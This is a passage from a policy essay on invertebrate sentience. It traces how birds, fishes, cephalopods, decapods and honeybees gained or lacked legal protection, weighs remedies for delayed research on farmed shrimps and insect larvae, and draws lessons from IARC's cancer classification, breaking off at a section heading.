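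Perl and colleagues found that the share of insect papers with a statement about the animals' treatment rose from zero in 2003 to about 8 per cent in 2022. Most of the increase came from *Animal Behaviour*, the only one of the 15 journals that required such a statement for invertebrates. In the other 14, the share reached only about 1 per cent. Requiring a statement for publication evidently has much more effect than voluntary guidelines, although a statement does not prove that the animals were treated well.

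Some researchers who doubt that insects can suffer still take precautions when experimenting on them. Adamo (2019) argues that insects are unlikely to feel pain as we understand it, but accepts that all animals may deserve respect. Undark reports that she chills her caterpillars before invasive experiments, partly to teach junior researchers to respect the lives in their care. The neuroscientist Matthew Cobb, who doubts that insects are conscious, puts fruit flies into a cold coma in a fridge instead of drowning them in alcohol.

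Adamo is more worried about compulsory rules. Her research includes finding efficient ways to kill ticks, and she warns that barriers to pest research could leave people suffering from the diseases pests carry. Rules can also be written before scientists know how to follow them. When the European Union extended its protections to cephalopods, it encouraged anaesthesia although, according to Undark, no anaesthetics were known to work on them. A proportionate system could require only a short form for watching bees roll balls and reserve full review for experiments that cause injury or severe stress. It could also accept a reasonable attempt at anaesthesia where no method is proven.

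### Whether gentle tests prolong the harm

The main objection to this order of work is that it may protect a few laboratory animals but leave billions on farms unprotected for longer. If gentle tests persuade nobody, farms will continue as before while researchers work through the remaining steps. Farms slaughter more than a billion shrimps a day, so an experiment that injured 18 shrimps and brought humane slaughter forward by a day would seem easy to justify.

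The objection is strong when a painful experiment would bring reform sooner, but often it would not. A minister who doubts that shrimps are sentient may dismiss a wound study as readily as a memory test, and a farmer may have no plans to change whatever the result. Evidence from gentle experiments can also be enough, as it largely was when Birch classed adult insects as sentience candidates. A regulator can require cheap precautions, such as faster slaughter, without waiting for either kind of study.

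The comparison of numbers also proves too much if nothing limits it, because almost any cruelty to 18 animals looks small beside a billion deaths. An invasive study therefore needs to meet stricter conditions than a promise of useful knowledge:

1. The result could change a specific decision that affects far more animals, and the people who will make it have said what result would change their minds.
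2. Gentler tests, and studies of animals that are already injured, cannot answer the question in time.
3. The design has the controls and sample size to give a credible answer, with stopping rules fixed in advance.
4. The experimenters will use the least severe injury that could answer the question, with pain relief, a humane endpoint and a quick death if the animals must die.
5. Someone independent of the research team has reviewed the plan and agreed.

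A wound study of whiteleg shrimps could meet these conditions if a government had promised to require stunning after a positive result and the memory tests had been inconclusive. Repeating Crook's experiment on octopuses with the control group it lacked probably would not, because experimenters would injure more animals to improve a score that no longer affects any decision.

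## How animals have moved from open question to legal protection

Even a very good experiment may leave an animal's legal position unchanged. Birds, fishes, cephalopods and decapods have all gained some legal protection, but lawmakers rarely acted because of a single new result. They were more likely to act when they were already changing the law, or when protection would burden few people.

### Birds in the United States

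In 1970 the US Congress extended the Animal Welfare Act from dogs, cats, monkeys and a few other species to warm-blooded animals generally. Fischer and colleagues have worked out what scientists knew about birds by 1969. Researchers had identified brain regions in which birds integrate information and some of the pathways connecting them. They also knew that birds respond to painkillers and can learn to avoid something unpleasant. But results on nociceptors were mixed, and nobody had tested whether birds tend their wounds, weigh harm against reward or value pain relief when injured. Most of the work was on pigeons. Fischer and colleagues estimate that birds would have met three of the eight criteria, with weaker evidence for two others.

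They argue that if Congress was right to protect birds on such modest evidence, then the better evidence now available for some insects is also enough to justify legal protection. Adult flies and cockroaches meet six criteria. Insects as a class would meet seven if assessors pooled results from every species, as the estimate for birds does. Pooling favours insects, though, because there are about a million known insect species, compared with about 11,000 bird species.

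Fischer and colleagues argue that it was much easier in 1970 to regard a bird as an automaton than it is now. They are answering the possible objection that people already had good reason to think birds could suffer, so the experiments hardly mattered. Behaviourism, which discouraged psychologists from discussing inner experience, was still influential, and more people thought that consciousness required language or a neocortex. This is good evidence that scientists had doubts about birds, but it does not show that Congress considered those doubts. Congress protected "warm-blooded" animals, and warm blood is not one of the eight criteria.

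Birds also gained much less protection in 1970 than the argument implies. Congress let the secretary of agriculture decide which additional warm-blooded animals the Act would cover, and the department's regulations left birds out. In 2002 Congress amended the Act itself to exclude birds bred for research. The department issued its first standards for the care of other birds in 2023, after campaigners sued it over the delay.

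The argument can still hold despite this, because it depends on whether protecting birds in 1970 was the right decision. Most people would probably say it was, even though officials failed to carry it out. But the case is a weak precedent for rules that cost money, because no bird dealer had to pay for better cages on the basis of three criteria. By the time the standards arrived, the evidence about birds was far better.

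### Fishes and the trout experiments

UK law protected fishes in laboratories before the best-known experiments on whether they feel pain. The Animals (Scientific Procedures) Act 1986 covers all vertebrates, including fishes once they can feed independently.

In 2003 Lynne Sneddon, Victoria Braithwaite and Michael Gentle reported that rainbow trout have nociceptors on their heads that respond to pressure, heat and acid. They also injected bee venom or acid into the lips of some trout. These fish took much longer to start eating again than fish injected with salt water, and some rubbed their lips on the gravel.

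The results did not end the dispute. Mather (2019), in *Ethics and Care*, calls fish pain the most contentious area of research on non-mammal welfare. She recalls opponents almost trading insults after one researcher published an article on why fish do not feel pain. But official advice changed. In 2009, a European Food Safety Authority panel concluded that, on balance, the evidence indicated that some fish species can feel pain.

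Slaughter law has changed much more slowly. According to *Thirty Years to Decide How Fish Should Die*, from the campaigning newsletter Herbivore Club (2026), government advisers recommended legislation on fish slaughter in 1996, seven years before the trout study. They returned to the subject in 2014 and 2024, and eventually recommended compulsory stunning and inspections. The government promised new requirements in December 2025 but had published no draft legislation by October 2026.

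Fish Farmer's *England announces intention to improve farmed fish welfare* reports that even this promise is subject to consultation. Three government bodies told the charity Animal Equality that they do not routinely inspect fish slaughter, although UK farms kill up to 77 million fish a year. One of them, the Animal and Plant Health Agency, defended the system, noting that officials inspect fish farms and investigate reports of cruelty.

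The delay began before the trout experiments and continued for two decades after them, so a lack of evidence cannot explain it. Mather suggests that people care less about fishes because they rarely see them alive and cannot read feelings in their faces. The cost of stunning equipment and inspections probably matters too, since nobody had to pay for either when Parliament included fishes in a general law on experiments.

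### Cephalopods in laboratories

In 1993 the UK extended the 1986 Act to one invertebrate species, the common octopus, so scientists could still avoid the rules by using a different species of octopus. Two years earlier, the Institute of Medical Ethics working party had published the criteria that the 2021 review team later adapted. Biologists had studied the common octopus for decades, but nobody had yet done anything like Crook's experiment on pain relief, so the case for protection depended largely on the animal's complex brain and ability to learn.

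Directive 2010/63/EU closed this gap by covering all cephalopods used in research. In the preamble, EU legislators cited scientific evidence that cephalopods can experience pain, suffering and distress. They did not explain why they had left out decapods. The European Food Safety Authority's 2005 opinion on research animals had recommended protecting both cephalopods and decapods, as well as lampreys and hagfish. The authority's experts thought that the largest decapods had a pain system and considerable ability to learn.

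The legislators may have found the evidence about decapods too weak. Elwood's first experiment with shocked hermit crabs came out in 2009, when negotiations on the directive were already under way. But the legislators included nautiluses, which met only one criterion even in 2021. They were willing to generalise from octopuses to relatives that hardly anyone had tested, and could have generalised from crabs in the same way. Octopuses' reputation for intelligence may have helped cephalopods as a group.

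Laboratory protections did not extend to cephalopods caught at sea. Fishing crews in European waters kill them by clubbing them, slicing the brain, turning the mantle inside out or leaving them to suffocate in a net bag. In 2021 Birch and colleagues could not recommend any of these methods as humane, and they knew of no humane method that would work on a large commercial scale.

### Decapods and the 2022 Act

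The Animal Welfare (Sentience) Bill covered only vertebrates when the UK government introduced it in May 2021. Campaigners wanted decapods included, and Defra had commissioned Birch's team to review the evidence. The team reported in November, drawing on, by its own count, "over 300 scientific studies". *Invertebrate sentience and sustainable seafood*, written by members of the team, reports that the government then expanded the bill to cover cephalopods and decapods. The bill became law in April 2022.

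The evidence was stronger for true crabs, which met five criteria, than for the group containing crayfish and clawed lobsters, which met only three, the same number that Fischer and colleagues give for birds as of 1969. But the team was never highly confident that a group failed a criterion, and it thought the law could reasonably generalise from well-studied crabs to lobsters.

The team asked for more than ministers delivered. It advised that decapods and cephalopods met the stricter test for inclusion in the Animal Welfare Act 2006, which protects captive animals from unnecessary suffering. It also recommended that the government:

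- stop the sale of live decapods to untrained buyers;
- restore a ban on removing crabs' claws before returning them to the sea, which had applied in the UK from 1986 until an EU regulation overrode it in 2000;
- ban boiling decapods alive without effective electrical stunning, wherever a more humane method is available.

Ministers followed the advice on the bill. The bill imposed no new duties on fishing crews or restaurants, and affected them only through how ministers consider animal welfare when making policy. The government did not add decapods or cephalopods to the 2006 Act, a change that would have created duties for people who keep them.

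### Live boiling after the Act

A cook could therefore still boil live lobsters after April 2022 without breaching the new Act. In LSE's *Seeing animals differently* (2025), Birch describes this as unfinished business and calls for guidance that explicitly rules out some slaughter methods. The article also describes the Act as the first protection for decapods in UK animal welfare law. That description leaves out the old ban on removing claws and a general duty in the rules on killing animals.

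England and Wales have separate Welfare of Animals at the Time of Killing Regulations, and under Schedule 4 of each, anyone killing an invertebrate must not cause it avoidable pain, distress or suffering. *Decapod Crustaceans under the Law* (UK Human Rights Blog, 2026) describes a letter in which the Animal Law Foundation and others argue that this already makes live boiling unlawful. A competent person can split a lobster's body in no more than ten seconds, whereas boiling can take several minutes, so they argue that the suffering is avoidable.

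The argument is strong if a court accepts that lobsters can suffer. The 2022 Act supports that conclusion, but it defines "animal" only for its own purposes. A restaurant facing prosecution could argue that this definition does not prove its lobsters suffered. Official guidance would not fully remove this doubt, but restaurants would know what inspectors expect and cooks would know which methods to use instead.

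The Shellfish Association of Great Britain (SAGB), the industry's trade body, also wants to know what the rules require. In its *crustacean welfare statement* (2026), SAGB accepts that the rules seem to apply to decapods but notes that the government has given businesses and consumers no specific guidance on what they mean in practice.

The government promised such guidance in Defra's *Animal welfare strategy for England* (2025), published on 22 December. Restaurant Online's *Live boiling of crustaceans ruled incompatible with welfare law* (2025) reports that the guidance will identify acceptable killing methods and make clear that live boiling is not one of them. Despite the article's title, this was a policy commitment, not a court ruling.

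Others described the announcement as a ban. Crustacean Compassion's *Campaigners celebrate animal welfare win to ban boiling crabs and lobsters alive* (2025) welcomed it as one, and FoodNavigator's *Why live boiling crustaceans is set to be banned in the UK* (2026) gave 2030 as the date. The Staff Canteen's *UK government maintains plan to end boiling of live crustaceans* reported more accurately that the government had not changed the law or set a timetable for a ban, and had not yet issued guidance to restaurants.

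When the Animal Law Foundation asked the Welsh Government in July 2026 to issue its own guidance, it was still citing the commitment, not the guidance itself. Switzerland, Norway and New Zealand already prohibit boiling crustaceans alive. The British public would probably accept a similar rule, since almost 80 per cent of people in a YouGov poll said boiling the animals alive is unacceptable if they feel pain.

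Officials will have to be careful about what they recommend in its place. The 2021 team found that electrical stunning can induce a seizure-like state in larger decapods, but that it only reduces the nervous system's response to boiling water. The team considered stunning better than nothing and wanted more research on it, especially for small animals.

The duty to avoid causing avoidable suffering may also apply to many animals besides lobsters. The Animal Sentience Committee describes Schedule 4 as covering invertebrates in general, which would seem to include farmed fly larvae. The Committee found no guidance on what counts as avoidable suffering in any invertebrate, so an insect farmer who wanted to comply would have little information about how to do so.

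### Honeybees in EU law

The EU has recognised animals as sentient since the Treaty of Amsterdam in 1997, but its welfare law does not protect honeybees. Bava and colleagues consider this arbitrary, given that the EU directive on animal research protects cephalopods. They propose bringing honeybees under the directive in phases, consulting beekeepers and others, and creating an observatory to regularly review new evidence of sentience. Scientists would then need ethical approval for invasive procedures such as taking haemolymph (the insect equivalent of blood) samples.

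Bava and colleagues overstate how closely bees compare with octopuses. Octopuses met seven criteria in 2021, while the order containing bees met four in the review published a year later. They also cite an "opioid-like system" in bees, although insects lack the receptors needed to detect morphine. Their argument from consistency is better. EU legislators protected nautiluses because of the evidence about octopuses, so it is hard to see why bees should have to match octopuses to get the same protection.

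Even if the EU accepted the proposal, most honeybees would gain nothing from it, because the directive regulates experiments and excludes ordinary farming. The limits Bava and colleagues want on hive inspections and colony transport would require separate rules, and beekeepers would have to pay for any changes. A law on research would still be worth having, but improving the lives of most bees would need to start with beekeeping.

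### What moved each case

| Case | Evidence at the time | Main push | Legal step | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds, US | Three criteria, mostly from pigeons | Congress was expanding an existing law | Act extended in 1970 | First bird standards in 2023 |
| Fishes, UK | Few experiments on pain before 2003 | Laws that covered all vertebrates | Research law in 1986, general welfare law in 2006 | Slaughter law recommended in 1996 and promised in 2025 |
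| Cephalopods, UK and EU | Brain anatomy and learning, mainly in octopuses | Expert advice on research animals | One species in 1993, all cephalopods in 2010 | Still outside the UK's general welfare law |
| Decapods, UK | Five criteria for crabs, three for lobsters | Campaigners, a commissioned review and a bill already in Parliament | Sentience Act in 2022 | Guidance on live boiling promised in 2025 |
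| Honeybees, EU | Four criteria for their order | Researchers | None | Still outside EU welfare law |

No decisive experiment produced any of these legal steps. The trout study comes closest, but the law on animal research already covered fishes, and the government still has not written the slaughter rules. Crook's octopus experiment appeared more than ten years after the EU protected cephalopods.

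For decapods, the commissioned review made more difference than any one study. Elwood's work on hermit crabs had been in print for over a decade without changing UK law. Birch's team reviewed it alongside hundreds of other studies and gave ministers a specific recommendation while a suitable bill was before Parliament. Ministers could act on the recommendation by adding two groups of animals to the bill's definition of an animal.

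The low cost of these steps also helped. The EU directive affected the fairly small number of laboratories that used cephalopods, and the 2022 Act mainly affected government departments. Industries had less reason to fight these measures than they would a rule about slaughter. Protection has taken much longer where someone would have to pay for stunning equipment, inspections or better housing. A campaigner might therefore find it easier to win recognition for an animal than to change how people treat it, and should be wary of stopping at recognition.

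On 26 November 2026, 126 academics and other professionals wrote to Defra ministers about both stages. In their letter, which Veit (2026) reproduces in *Breaking News*, they ask the government to extend its other welfare laws to the animals it already recognises as sentient. They also want a clear process for deciding when new evidence should trigger a formal review, and they mention farmed insects as a group that needs a review. Without such a process, supporters of insects still have to persuade a minister to look at the evidence.

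## When research status becomes a reason for delay

The objection to the investigation priority category is that it would give officials a respectable reason to do nothing. A government that calls an animal an investigation priority can tell campaigners that it is already dealing with the issue. If nobody then does the research, farms can keep expanding while officials wait for evidence.

The framework's wording allows this delay. Birch's principle on precautions requires a policy decision "rather than leaving the matter unresolved indefinitely", but he wrote it for sentience candidates. His definition of an investigation priority contains no deadline. An animal that nobody studies could therefore remain an investigation priority forever, because it would still be plausible that research could make it a candidate.

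Birch clearly does not want research status to become a reason for delay, and he endorses the philosopher Daniel Steel's rule that scientific uncertainty should never paralyse policy. But he sets no deadline, so an official who had commissioned no research after ten years could still call the research urgent.

No government has adopted the category, so it has not delayed anything yet. We can still judge whether the risk of delay is real by looking at farmed shrimps and insect larvae, because companies have farmed both for years without knowing whether the animals can suffer.

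### How many animals are waiting

| | Farmed shrimps | Black soldier fly larvae and mealworms |
|---|---|---|
| Killed per year, recent estimate | 440 billion | 472 billion |
| Range | 300–620 billion | 51 billion–2.6 trillion |
| Killed in 2033, forecast | 763 billion | 4.9 trillion |
| Range | 520 billion–1.1 trillion | 1.8–17.3 trillion |
| Alive at any time, recent estimate | 230 billion | 38 billion |

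These are midpoint estimates by Rethink Priorities, which warns that even its wide ranges leave out some known sources of uncertainty. Farms kill similar numbers of larvae and shrimps each year, but they hold about six times as many shrimps at any moment because shrimps live longer.

Other estimates for insects are higher. Animal Charity Evaluators' *What is the current state of evidence for farmed insect sentience* (2023) gives 1 to 1.2 trillion a year, including crickets, while Center for Biological Diversity's *Insect farming factsheet* gives 1.9 trillion. The latter matches the 2025 midpoint in Rethink Priorities' *Investments into insect farming*, which uses investment in factories to model how many larvae they could produce. The model ignores demand, so actual production may be much lower.

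Shrimp farming is an established industry, and the forecast for 2033 extends the growth that international agencies expect in aquaculture. Even without growth, farms would kill another two trillion shrimps during five more years of waiting.

### Bankruptcies and new factories

The prospects for insect farming are much harder to judge. Rethink Priorities counts just under $2 billion of publicly disclosed investment up to June 2024, more than a third of it in companies that had closed or entered court-supervised restructuring. Investors put in $539 million in 2022, $306 million in 2023 and $64 million in the first half of 2024. Only two of the companies that had raised more than $10 million appeared to be making an operating profit.

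Companies have continued to fail since then. In December 2025 a French court ordered the liquidation of Ÿnsect, a mealworm producer that had raised over €600 million, according to AgTechNavigator's *Ÿnsect’s collapse raises big questions* (2025). LRT's *67 mln. eurų vertės vabzdžių baltymų gamyklą planavusi bendrovė „Divaks“ bankrutuoja* (2026) reports the bankruptcy of Divaks, a Lithuanian company that had planned a €67 million factory with about 100 jobs. Bambridge-Sutton's *Insect protein* (2026) attributes the industry's troubles to high costs, weak demand and consumers' disgust, and suggests that the industry may grow by selling feed for pets, farmed fish and other animals.

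Some companies are still expanding. FW.MEDIA's *INNOVAFEED lève 51 millions d'euros tout en supprimant 60 postes* (2026) reports that the French producer Innovafeed has raised €51 million. Innovafeed says it has increased output tenfold and cut production costs to a seventh since 2022. In October 2026 Volare opened a €15 million factory and secured €7.1 million to expand across Europe, according to Tech.eu's *Volare opens €15M 10,000 m² insect protein factory* (2026). Lim (2026), in *‘Earlier failures do not invalidate model’*, describes a €7.2 million investment in InsectBiotech, which wants to increase production in southern Spain.

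Insect farming may continue after a company goes bankrupt. AgFunderNews' *Judicial liquidation for Ÿnsect as insect farming sector ‘struggles to become competitive’* reports that Ÿnsect called for buyers to take over its assets and continue its work after the court's decision.

The fiftyfold growth that Sebo and Schukraft expected within a decade now looks unlikely. Rethink Priorities' midpoint estimate for production capacity in 2030 is less than half the figure in an influential 2021 forecast by Rabobank, a Dutch bank. That estimate predates Ÿnsect's liquidation, so it may also be too high. At that capacity, farms would still kill an estimated 3.9 trillion larvae in 2030. The fear of rapid growth is therefore better founded for shrimps than for larvae, although a struggling insect industry also has less money to study its animals.

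### How much funders spend on finding out

Research continues, but on a very small scale. In 2025, the Arthropoda Foundation spent $160,000 on seven studies. Fischer puts the number of animals farmed at a trillion or more, so this comes to roughly a dollar for every six million animals. Insect farms raised 400 times as much from investors in the first half of 2024, a poor period for the industry.

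That comparison leaves out money from universities, companies and other charities, and nobody seems to have published a total. Birch and Chittka, for example, have started a project on the welfare needs of crickets and black soldier fly larvae. But even funders interested in animal welfare spend little on invertebrates. Grilo says in the discussion of Fischer's appeal for donations that only about 9 per cent of Wild Animal Initiative's grant money has gone to invertebrate projects.

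More money would help, but someone also has to organise the studies. In November 2025 the Arthropoda Foundation was $55,000 short of the $205,000 it wanted for 2026, and it had no paid staff. Fischer thought a part-time employee, costing about $45,000, could help develop new projects.

The strongest evidence for the charge is the gap between the research that scientists requested and what followed. In *Edible insects* (2018), Pali-Schöll, Binder and colleagues called for research on insects' needs, farming systems and humane killing, and for these problems to be solved before anyone promoted or established intensive insect farming. Insect farms raised more than $900 million between the start of 2022 and the middle of 2024. In 2025, Browning and Veit found that nobody had validated any welfare indicator for black soldier flies, the insects that had attracted the most investment.

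### Why the evidence may never arrive

A farm that pays for a study of larvae may learn that it needs expensive new equipment, and it can avoid both expenses by not funding the study. Birch warns against "the deliberate cultivation of pockets of ignorance", in which people decide that if the animals can suffer, it is better not to know.

The same thing can happen without deliberate avoidance, because a company that is short of money has little reason to fund research that doesn't increase sales. Even after raising its €51 million, Innovafeed plans to stop research on rearing at one site and move only part of it to its main factory. Much of that research may have concerned productivity rather than welfare, but people who study how larvae grow are well placed to notice when something is wrong with the larvae.

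Delay also makes later rules more expensive. Rethink Priorities assumes that an investment takes two to seven years to produce a working farm, so officials who wait will face factories designed before there were any rules. Suppose that equipment that kills larvae faster adds €1 million to the cost of a new factory but costs €3 million to install in an existing one. A citizens' panel might consider the first sum proportionate and the second excessive, even though the larvae would benefit equally. A government that waits could therefore cause a reasonable precaution to fail Birch's tests.

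Birch addresses a similar problem with AI by proposing that rules on systems that might become sentient should "run ahead" of current technology and take account of where it could credibly go. A forecast of tenfold growth in insect farming seems a good reason to apply this principle to farms too, though Birch doesn't do so.

Producers can also defend an existing practice by saying there is no proof it causes suffering, as some in the shellfish industry do with eyestalk ablation. Birch calls this a form of status quo bias. The label "investigation priority" could strengthen this defence, because producers could cite it as official confirmation that the evidence is too weak.

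Companies do not always apply the same standard to their own claims. In 2023, Ÿnsect's website described killing insects with steam as humane, but Birch notes that the website cited no evidence.

### The case for patience

Some delay is unavoidable. A good study of larvae needs a trained researcher, a laboratory that can keep the animals and often several years of work, so a lack of results after two years doesn't show that anyone is stalling.

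Rules that come too early may also protect harmful practices. A report for the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization recommended freezing or shredding insects to reduce their suffering. Birch agrees that shredding may be the best current method but worries about freezing unless it is very fast. Crabs take more than an hour to die in a home freezer, and slow freezing might be just as bad for insects. If a government had written the UN advice into law, farms could have complied by killing larvae slowly. Pali-Schöll and colleagues add that the most humane method may differ between species and growth stages. Early rules should therefore be few and easy to change, but this is not a reason to have none.

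Supporters of insect farming also argue that it could replace something worse. Farms can raise larvae in stacked trays in a small building, feed them on waste and use them instead of fishmeal, which would spare wild fish. However, Pali-Schöll and colleagues knew of no reliable calculation of the total environmental impact of large insect farms in Western climates. The Center for Biological Diversity, a campaign group, argues that the industry has not delivered the benefits it promised. Rethink Priorities points out that feed made from insects could also help other animal farming expand, in which case the larvae would be additional victims if they can suffer.

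Even if the environmental case for insect farming is sound, it does not depend on killing larvae slowly or leaving them unstudied. It is a stronger reason to keep the farms open than to excuse them from paying for research.

### Four remedies and their costs

| Remedy | How it would work | Main cost or weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Dated review | A regulator reconsiders the classification by a fixed date and publishes its reasons | The regulator can decide that nothing has changed and set another date |
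| Automatic promotion | The law treats the animal as a candidate if specified studies are unfinished by the date | Officials may have to choose precautions with little evidence |
| Cap on expansion | Farms cannot exceed a set number of animals until the studies are complete | Companies lose production, and existing farms gain protection from new competitors |
| Levy | Producers pay a small charge that funds independent studies | Nobody has to act on the results |

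Setting a date to review the classification is the cheapest remedy and the easiest to introduce. The review should come soon enough to influence factories that companies are still planning, so three years would be better than ten. But a regulator with no new evidence can renew the old classification.

Automatic promotion would make delay harder, because a lack of research would start to disadvantage the farms. Animal Charity Evaluators already uses a similar default, assuming that farmed insects are sentient until evidence shows otherwise. A charity can adopt that assumption when it decides where to send donations, but a regulator has to justify the burdens it imposes on other people.

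A missed deadline is not evidence that larvae can suffer, so it would be misleading to announce that they had become sentience candidates. The law could leave the scientific assessment unchanged but require officials to treat larvae as they would a candidate, by putting precautions to a public process and reaching a decision.

Companies might try to avoid stronger rules by producing quick, poor studies before the deadline, so independent experts should decide which studies count. Opponents of farming would have an incentive to let the deadline pass, since they could then get stronger rules. The law should therefore make a named body responsible for completing the research and give it enough money.

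A cap on farming is the most direct way to limit the harm if the animals turn out to be sentient. Keeping shrimp farming at its present size would mean about 320 billion fewer deaths in 2033 than forecast, but only if every major producing country took part. A cap should count animals rather than tonnes, because a farm could stay within a tonnage limit while killing more, smaller larvae. It should also have an end date, like the time-limited bans Birch suggests for some organoid research.

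Caps can be very expensive for a young industry. Innovafeed's production costs fell as its output grew, and a strict cap in 2022 might have left it unable to compete. The cost is easier to justify if a company can get the cap lifted by paying for the studies.

A levy would suit shrimp farming better than insect farming because so many shrimp are farmed. A charge of a thousandth of a US cent per shrimp would raise $4.4 million a year, enough for about 190 studies the size of the average one the Arthropoda Foundation funded in 2025. A levy on insect farms would raise much less. Innovafeed has produced just over 15,000 tonnes of protein and oil since 2022, so a charge of €10 a tonne would have raised about €150,000 in roughly four years. Public funders would therefore have to pay for most of the early research on larvae.

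The law would need to state clearly what the levy is for. American dairy farmers pay a compulsory charge called a checkoff, and some in Wisconsin sued over how the money was used. According to Protein Report's *Ayana Bio acquires Meati fermentation tanks* (2026), the US Department of Agriculture then agreed to stop spending checkoff money on environmental, social and governance projects. Shrimp farmers might bring a similar case against studies that could lead to stricter rules.

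For shrimps, a levy combined with a review by a set date looks best, because the levy would pay for studies and the review would oblige someone to consider them. If the regulator missed the date, promotion could be automatic. For larvae, conditions on new factories are more promising, since companies are still building the industry and have little money for a levy.

All four remedies leave a period in which the animals need some protection. Austria provides part of it through a general ban on cruelty. Pali-Schöll and colleagues explain that the ban covers all invertebrates and forbids unjustified harm, such as tearing off a fly's wing, whether or not the fly feels it. But Austria's rules on keeping animals exclude insects, and its official guideline on farming insects for food does not mention animal protection. The EU directive on farmed animals also excludes invertebrates. A general ban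 helps against obvious abuse but gives a larva farmer very little guidance.

### How to recognise a stalled research programme

An outsider can judge whether research is making progress without understanding insect brains, because most of the signs are in budgets, published plans and official replies.

| What to check | Live programme | Stalled programme |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | A published list says which studies would answer each one | Officials call only for "more research" |
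| Money | A named funder has committed money for the coming years | Everyone agrees that somebody else should pay |
| Work | Researchers have staff, animals and a date for results | New reviews keep summarising the same old experiments |
| Access | Independent scientists can visit farms and publish what they find | Companies control the visits or the results |
| Use | A regulator has said what result would change the rules, and by when | No decision depends on the answer |
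| Standard of proof | It stays the same when results arrive | Each new result brings a demand for stronger evidence |

Research on shrimps and larvae is somewhat active, with funded studies and published calls for more. Its main weakness is that no regulator has promised to act on a particular result by a particular date. Comparing today's list of unanswered questions with an old one can also help show whether research is making progress. Humane killing was on the list that Pali-Schöll and colleagues drew up in 2018, and it was still among the Arthropoda Foundation's priorities for 2026.

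## What cancer and chemical classification can teach

Regulators of chemicals have had to act on incomplete evidence for more than fifty years, and they have tried several measures that Birch's scheme lacks, including deadlines and a general duty on producers to supply data. The best-known classification comes from the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), the World Health Organization's cancer research agency. Since 1971 its experts have sorted more than a thousand agents by the strength of the evidence that they can cause cancer. An agent may be a chemical, a virus, an occupation such as painting or a habit such as smoking.

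### How IARC sorts agents

In July 2026, IARC's online database listed this many agents in each group:

| Group | Meaning | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Carcinogenic to humans | 135 |
| 2A | Probably carcinogenic to humans | 98 |
| 2B | Possibly carcinogenic to humans | 329 |
| 3 | Not classifiable | 498 |

The experts separately rate the evidence on whether exposed people get more cancer, whether exposed laboratory animals do, and whether the agent has effects typical of known carcinogens, such as damaging DNA or suppressing the immune system. They call the third kind mechanistic evidence. Evidence about people is "sufficient" if the experts can reasonably rule out chance, bias and confounding (the influence of something else that goes along with the exposure). It is "limited" if a causal link is credible but they cannot rule these out.

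IARC (2019) sets out rules for combining the ratings:

- An agent belongs in Group 1 if there is sufficient evidence in people. It can also get there through sufficient evidence in animals together with strong mechanistic evidence in exposed people.
- Group 2A generally requires two of the following: limited evidence in people, sufficient evidence in animals, and strong mechanistic evidence. At least one must involve people or human cells or tissues.
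- Group 2B generally requires only one of them.
- Most other agents go into Group 3.

Cannabis smoking entered Group 2A in December 2026. Reuters' *Cannabis smoking probably causes cancer, WHO research agency says* (2026) reports that the experts had limited evidence linking it to testicular cancer and strong evidence that the smoke causes biological changes associated with cancer. In June 2026, IARC (2026) placed two chemicals that soften plastic, BBzP and DINP, only in Group 2B, despite sufficient evidence in animals and strong mechanistic evidence. The evidence of cancer in people was inadequate, and two supporting lines of evidence are enough for Group 2A only if at least one involves people or human tissue.

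The 2021 sentience review instead counted how many criteria an animal met, so an animal could reach "substantial evidence" on its nervous system alone. A combining rule like IARC's could prevent this by requiring some evidence from both brain and behaviour, without anyone having to agree on numerical weights.

A new working group assesses each batch of agents. Its members meet in Lyon for about eight days and aim for broad, though not necessarily unanimous, agreement. They may depart from the rules for combining evidence if they explain why. Members may not lead the discussion of a study they worked on. The same rule would suit sentience research, where the people who run experiments often review them too.

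### Hazard and risk

IARC's groups are about hazard, not risk. A hazard is something that can cause cancer, while a risk is the probability of cancer at a given level of exposure. Tobacco smoking and processed meat are both in Group 1 because experts are confident that both cause cancer, but smoking is far more dangerous. "Probably" means only that the evidence is stronger than for "possibly", and neither word stands for a percentage.

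For a crab, the hazard question is whether it can suffer at all. The risk question is how likely it is to suffer, and how badly, if a cook stuns it and then boils it. Birch's definition of a sentience candidate combines the two, because it also requires that enough is known to protect the animal. Under IARC's approach, regulators would consider that later, when they assessed the risk.

### One agent that moved up and one that moved down

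Manufacturers used the chemical PFOA in non-stick and stain-resistant coatings. IARC's experts put it in Group 2B in 2014, citing limited evidence that it causes kidney and testicular cancer. In 2023 they moved it straight to Group 1, although they still rated the evidence that it causes cancer in people as limited.

The other two streams of evidence had changed. Zahm, Bonde and colleagues (2023) report in *Carcinogenicity of perfluorooctanoic acid and perfluorooctanesulfonic acid* that rats of both sexes developed tumours in a well-conducted feeding study. Research on exposed people had also linked PFOA to weaker vaccine responses and to changes in the chemical marks that affect how genes work.

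The commentary *Understanding IARC's PFOA and PFOS carcinogenicity assessments* (2024) argues that the experts overstated the evidence and that the links in human studies are weak and inconsistent. But the experts did not base the higher classification on those studies, so a critic would have to refute the evidence from rats or the mechanistic evidence to overturn it.

IARC put coffee in Group 2B in 1991 because of limited evidence that it causes bladder cancer, and moved it down to Group 3 in 2016. IARC's *Q&A on Monographs Volume 116* (2018) explains that many of the early studies did not adequately account for smoking, which is a major cause of bladder cancer and often goes with drinking coffee. The 2016 working group considered nearly 500 studies of people and found no consistent link in the better recent ones. It thought coffee unlikely to cause breast, prostate or pancreatic cancer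 but could reach no conclusion about more than 20 other cancers, so the move to Group 3 did not mean coffee was safe.

Sentience research has confounding problems of its own. For example, sugar may make a bee hungrier rather than more optimistic. A classification therefore needs a way to downgrade animals as well as upgrade them. Under the 2022 Act, UK ministers have no way to remove crabs. Sceptics would have less reason to resist adding an animal if later evidence could lead to its removal.

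### The list of agents to review next

IARC keeps a separate list of agents it should review in the next few years. *Advisory Group recommendations on priorities for the IARC Monographs* (Berrington de González, Masten and colleagues, 2024) describes how 28 scientists from 22 countries sorted more than 200 candidates into high, medium and no priority. The scientists asked whether people are currently exposed to the agent and whether the existing evidence could support a new or updated classification. They rated cannabis smoking, for example, a high priority.

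IARC gave microplastics no priority because it had too little evidence to classify them. Under a definition like Birch's, they would be an obvious investigation priority, since people are widely exposed to them and research could plausibly change their status. IARC's list identifies agents that are ready for review, while Birch's identifies animals that need more research.

A government would need both a research list and a review list for animals. Snails belong on the research list, while penaeid shrimps may soon belong on the review list because new evidence about them is appearing. IARC also lets the public nominate agents, whereas the UK's 2022 Act gives the public no right to nominate animals.

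### What each tier triggers

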